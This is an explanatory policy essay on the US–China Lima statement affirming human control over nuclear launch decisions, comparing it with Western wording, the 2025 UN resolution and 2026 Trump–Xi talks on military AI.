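The Chinese government does not seem to have given its own explanation of how it came to accept the nuclear sentence. Its spokesperson only listed the sentence among the results in an overview of the Lima meeting. The nearest thing to a Chinese account comes from an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security, which the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing had run since October 2019. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who led the American delegation, discussed it at a joint webinar two months after Lima, transcribed in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). He said that human control of nuclear launch decisions was one of the areas where the two teams had agreed over eleven rounds of talks, and that he was proud the presidents had endorsed it.

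Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, who had attended from the beginning, said the Chinese participants had wanted to open a channel of communication and build trust. The teams published a shared glossary of AI terms in August 2024, three months before Lima. Andrew Forrest credited the glossary with the presidents' statement, but his foundation had paid for the dialogue, so he had an obvious interest in thinking so. The dialogue shows that the idea was acceptable to Chinese experts close to policy, but not that they persuaded their government. Their agreement did not lead China to endorse the Seoul text.

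The difference between the two texts is a better clue. The Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the Seoul clause covers every action critical to "informing and executing" that decision and came in a long document that others had drafted. China could accept the Lima sentence without promising anything about the software that feeds information to its leaders, and without joining a framework associated with Washington. The timing may also have helped. Donald Trump had won the American presidential election eleven days before the meeting, and the Chinese ministry presented the summit as a way to keep relations stable until he took office.

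Between June and November, China may have become willing to state jointly with the United States that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, without changing its own view of nuclear command. No Chinese official had publicly defended letting a machine make that decision, and Chhabra had said only that China had not agreed to the American position.

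## What the Lima statement covers and what has become of it

The Lima sentence affirms "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It covers only that decision, which is one point in a long process. The verb "maintain" implies that people already make the decision in both countries, so neither government was promising to change anything. "Control over the decision" is also looser than a rule that a human must decide. A leader could set a machine in peacetime to retaliate if an attack killed the country's leadership, and then argue that a person had made the decision in advance. Most people would call that a breach, but the wording leaves this open.

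The three Western nuclear powers' 2022 formula is much broader than the Lima statement. It calls for human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" the decision. "Informing" covers the warnings and analysis that reach a leader beforehand, and "executing" covers the steps the armed forces take to carry out the order. American policy also covers decisions to stop using nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, the Trump administration reaffirmed this policy in May 2026, promising to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions. The United States therefore claims to follow a stricter rule than the one it shares with China.

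The ban that the South China Morning Post predicted in 2023 would have gone further than either text by barring AI from controlling warheads, even under human supervision.

### A worked example

Suppose a satellite picks up a burst of heat over the ocean during a crisis. Software compares the signal with thousands of earlier ones and classifies it as a missile launch. A second program combines this alert with radar data and intelligence reports, and writes a one-page assessment for the president stating that an attack is probable, that the warheads may land in twelve minutes, and that three responses are available. The president talks to advisers and orders a retaliatory strike. A communications system then encodes the order and routes it to the missile crews.

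| Step in the invented example | Lima statement | Western wording |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted detection | Leaves it open | Covers it, if detection is critical to the decision |
| AI-generated assessment | Leaves it open | Covers it |
| The leader's decision | Clearly covers it | Covers it |
| Transmission of the order | Leaves it open once a person has decided | Covers it |

If the communications system sent a launch order that nobody had given, that would violate the Lima statement, because no person would have made the decision. Cases are harder to judge when software acts after a real order, such as by picking which unit fires or assigning a new target when a missile fails. It is unclear whether assigning a new target counts as a new "decision to use nuclear weapons".

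The Western wording covers more of the process, but it is not precise either. The text does not define "critical" or "involvement", and an officer who glances at the assessment and forwards it to the president is arguably involved.

A false alarm in 1983 shows why the earlier steps matter. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a 2025 report by Su, Wan and colleagues for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes how Oko, the Soviet Union's partly automated early-warning system, malfunctioned and falsely indicated an incoming American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false. He worked at the assessment stage and had no authority to launch anything. A government could replace an officer in his position with a program and still comply with the Lima sentence, as long as a leader made the final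 decision. Under the Western wording, it would have to keep a person involved in the assessment.

### Deciding on a machine's advice

A president who approves a strike has formally made the decision, even if it rests entirely on the software's output. Su and colleagues describe the danger as automation bias, in which people gradually stop questioning a machine's suggestions and mistake them for their own judgement. An outsider could not tell from the formal approval whether the president had examined the evidence or simply accepted the recommendation.

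Suppose the detection software catches 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm for one in 1,000 harmless signals. If one signal in 100,000 comes from a real attack, the software will raise about 100 false alarms for each real one. A president who sees "99% detection rate" in the assessment might think an attack is almost certain, when the chance is about 1%. That chance would be higher in a crisis, but nobody could say by how much. There have been so few nuclear crises that engineers have very little data for training or checking such a system.

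The president would also have very little time. Su and colleagues quote Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel from China's missile force, who put the country's nuclear reaction time at "within a few minutes". They also cite an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, who said that in May 2025 his government had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming Indian cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead. The distance between the United States and China usually allows more time, but American bases in Asia are much closer to China.

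There is still a case for using AI in early warning. Software that sorts sensor data faster could give a leader more time to think, and people misread radar screens too. But the benefit depends on how the armed forces use that time and on whether advisers can check the software's conclusion against a source that doesn't depend on it, and the Lima statement addresses neither.

### The debate over its value

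One of many criticisms of the statement is that neither government has defined "human control". Su and colleagues point out that each country may understand it differently. One may mean that a person must approve each step, and the other that a person can intervene. The two countries also use the term "nuclear command, control and communications" differently, so follow-up talks would have to begin by agreeing on definitions. In China the term refers mainly to software and technical systems, while the American definition includes the infrastructure for planning, decision-making and directing forces.

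Checking compliance would be as hard as it would have been under the ban predicted in 2023, because inspectors would need access to some of a state's most secret systems to learn how an assessment reaches its leader. The statement has no legal force, so either government could abandon it without withdrawing from a treaty.

The Lima statement also leaves out autonomous conventional weapons, which can affect nuclear risks. Su and colleagues describe a May 2025 strike in which India used cruise missiles with AI-based guidance and target recognition against an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. The attack raised fears of nuclear escalation, although no machine made a nuclear decision. Two countries could therefore comply fully with the statement and still get into that kind of crisis.

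The statement's defenders can concede most of this. The Arms Control Association calls the commitments of the nuclear-armed states "meaningful first steps", while warning that they leave other risks unaddressed. The sentence is the first position the two countries have shared on the subject, and it gives their officials a text to cite and a starting point if they meet again. Other governments can also promote human control over nuclear use more easily now that the United States and China have both accepted it. Pakistan has urged all nuclear-armed states to endorse the principle, and India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, said in February 2026 that decisions on nuclear use would remain under human control. There is no evidence that Lima caused either statement.

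The Lima statement could restrain either government in the future, although it probably did not in 2024. The most common objection is that the two governments promised not to do something neither wanted to do. But Su and colleagues expect that nuclear-armed states may become more inclined to automate as they seek to respond at machine speed, and a rule is much easier to agree on before anyone has a reason to break it. Still, the statement's value depends heavily on what the two governments do with it, and for a long time they did little. As late as July 2026, the Arms Control Association found no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on putting the principle into practice.

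### China's white paper and the UN vote

In November 2025, a year after Lima, the Chinese government published a white paper on arms control. According to the Arms Control Association, it called for humans to take "ultimate responsibility" and for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control. Unlike the Lima statement, this is not limited to nuclear weapons. But "relevant" could exclude many systems, and China could easily meet a standard of human control because it counts a weapon as autonomous only if nobody can oversee or stop it. The white paper also sets out China's own policy, so it adds nothing to what Beijing has agreed with Washington.

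That autumn, Mexico proposed the first UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command and control, and the Assembly adopted it on 1 December. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2025), takes note of the Lima sentence and urges other states to make similar declarations. Its next paragraph sets out the broader "informing and executing" wording and attributes it to France and Britain alone, although the United States had helped to write it.

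The Assembly then went well beyond the Lima statement. It demanded human control and oversight of nuclear "command, control and communications systems", including those that use AI. In the worked example, this would cover all four steps. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies ruling out systems that start a decision on nuclear use by themselves, and to voluntarily tell other countries how they apply those policies.

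According to the United Nations, 118 states voted in favour, nine voted against and 44 abstained. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) gives a count of 115 to eight, also with 44 abstentions, for the vote in the Assembly's disarmament committee. The nine opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. China was not among them and must have abstained, since *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, reports that every nuclear weapons state either abstained or opposed the text.

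Neither party to the Lima statement supported a resolution that cited it. This does not show that they had changed their minds about human control, and the Trump administration reaffirmed the American policy six months later. They may have disliked the resolution's wider scope, or other countries asking how they run their nuclear forces. Klare quotes the American delegation's complaint about "creating a global governance regime", but that complaint was about a separate resolution on military AI in general.

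Even sympathetic governments found fault with the nuclear resolution. In the debate recorded in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Switzerland's delegate said his country had voted in favour but thought the text did not address the particular problems of ensuring human control over nuclear weapons. He also wanted it to say more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between the risks and opportunities of AI. Egypt's delegate criticised the nuclear powers for rejecting Mexico's efforts to find common ground, even after Mexico had weakened the text.

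The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026, and RSIS considers this platform for further dialogue the resolution's main achievement. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, is more reserved, calling the resolution a cautious move still limited by rivalry and uneven commitments.

### Trump and Xi in 2026

After a summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026, the American government announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel could be more useful in an emergency than another declaration. In the worked example, the president's advisers might use it to ask whether the heat signal came from a test or an accident. This would work only if both governments treated a suspected launch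 as an AI incident and answered within minutes.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, at that year's APEC summit. On 20 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, also quotes him saying that the technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions" and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

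The first version covers "any" military decision, while the others cover only major actions or the launch of major operations. Under the narrower versions, a general could order an offensive and leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets, because a human was involved in launching it. A single autonomous drone's attack on a tank might not count as a major action. "Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", and the first version implies that AI will be making military decisions.

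The requirement for human involvement that Bessent described is broader than the 2023 prediction but much weaker. It includes conventional operations, which the Lima statement left out, and would surely cover a nuclear strike, as a major military action. The South China Morning Post had predicted a ban on AI in autonomous weapons, but this requirement would allow both countries to keep building such weapons and might not even restrict how they use them.

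The evidence for the agreement is also weaker than it was for Lima. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement. Trump said only that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and gave no details, while China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The Chinese phrase is consistent with Bessent's but does not confirm a specific rule for military operations. A week after Bessent's interview, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

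Bessent insisted that competition over AI would not affect the agreement. That competition continued in the week of the summit, when the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put the Shenzhen understanding in writing.

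Wider negotiations on autonomous weapons went badly that week. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to move towards a binding treaty with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) blamed Moscow for holding up the talks. By 24 November, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) was describing the effort as having failed.

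At a UN conference on 4 December, the 75 countries that have ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control and warned about the use of AI in nuclear command. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report.
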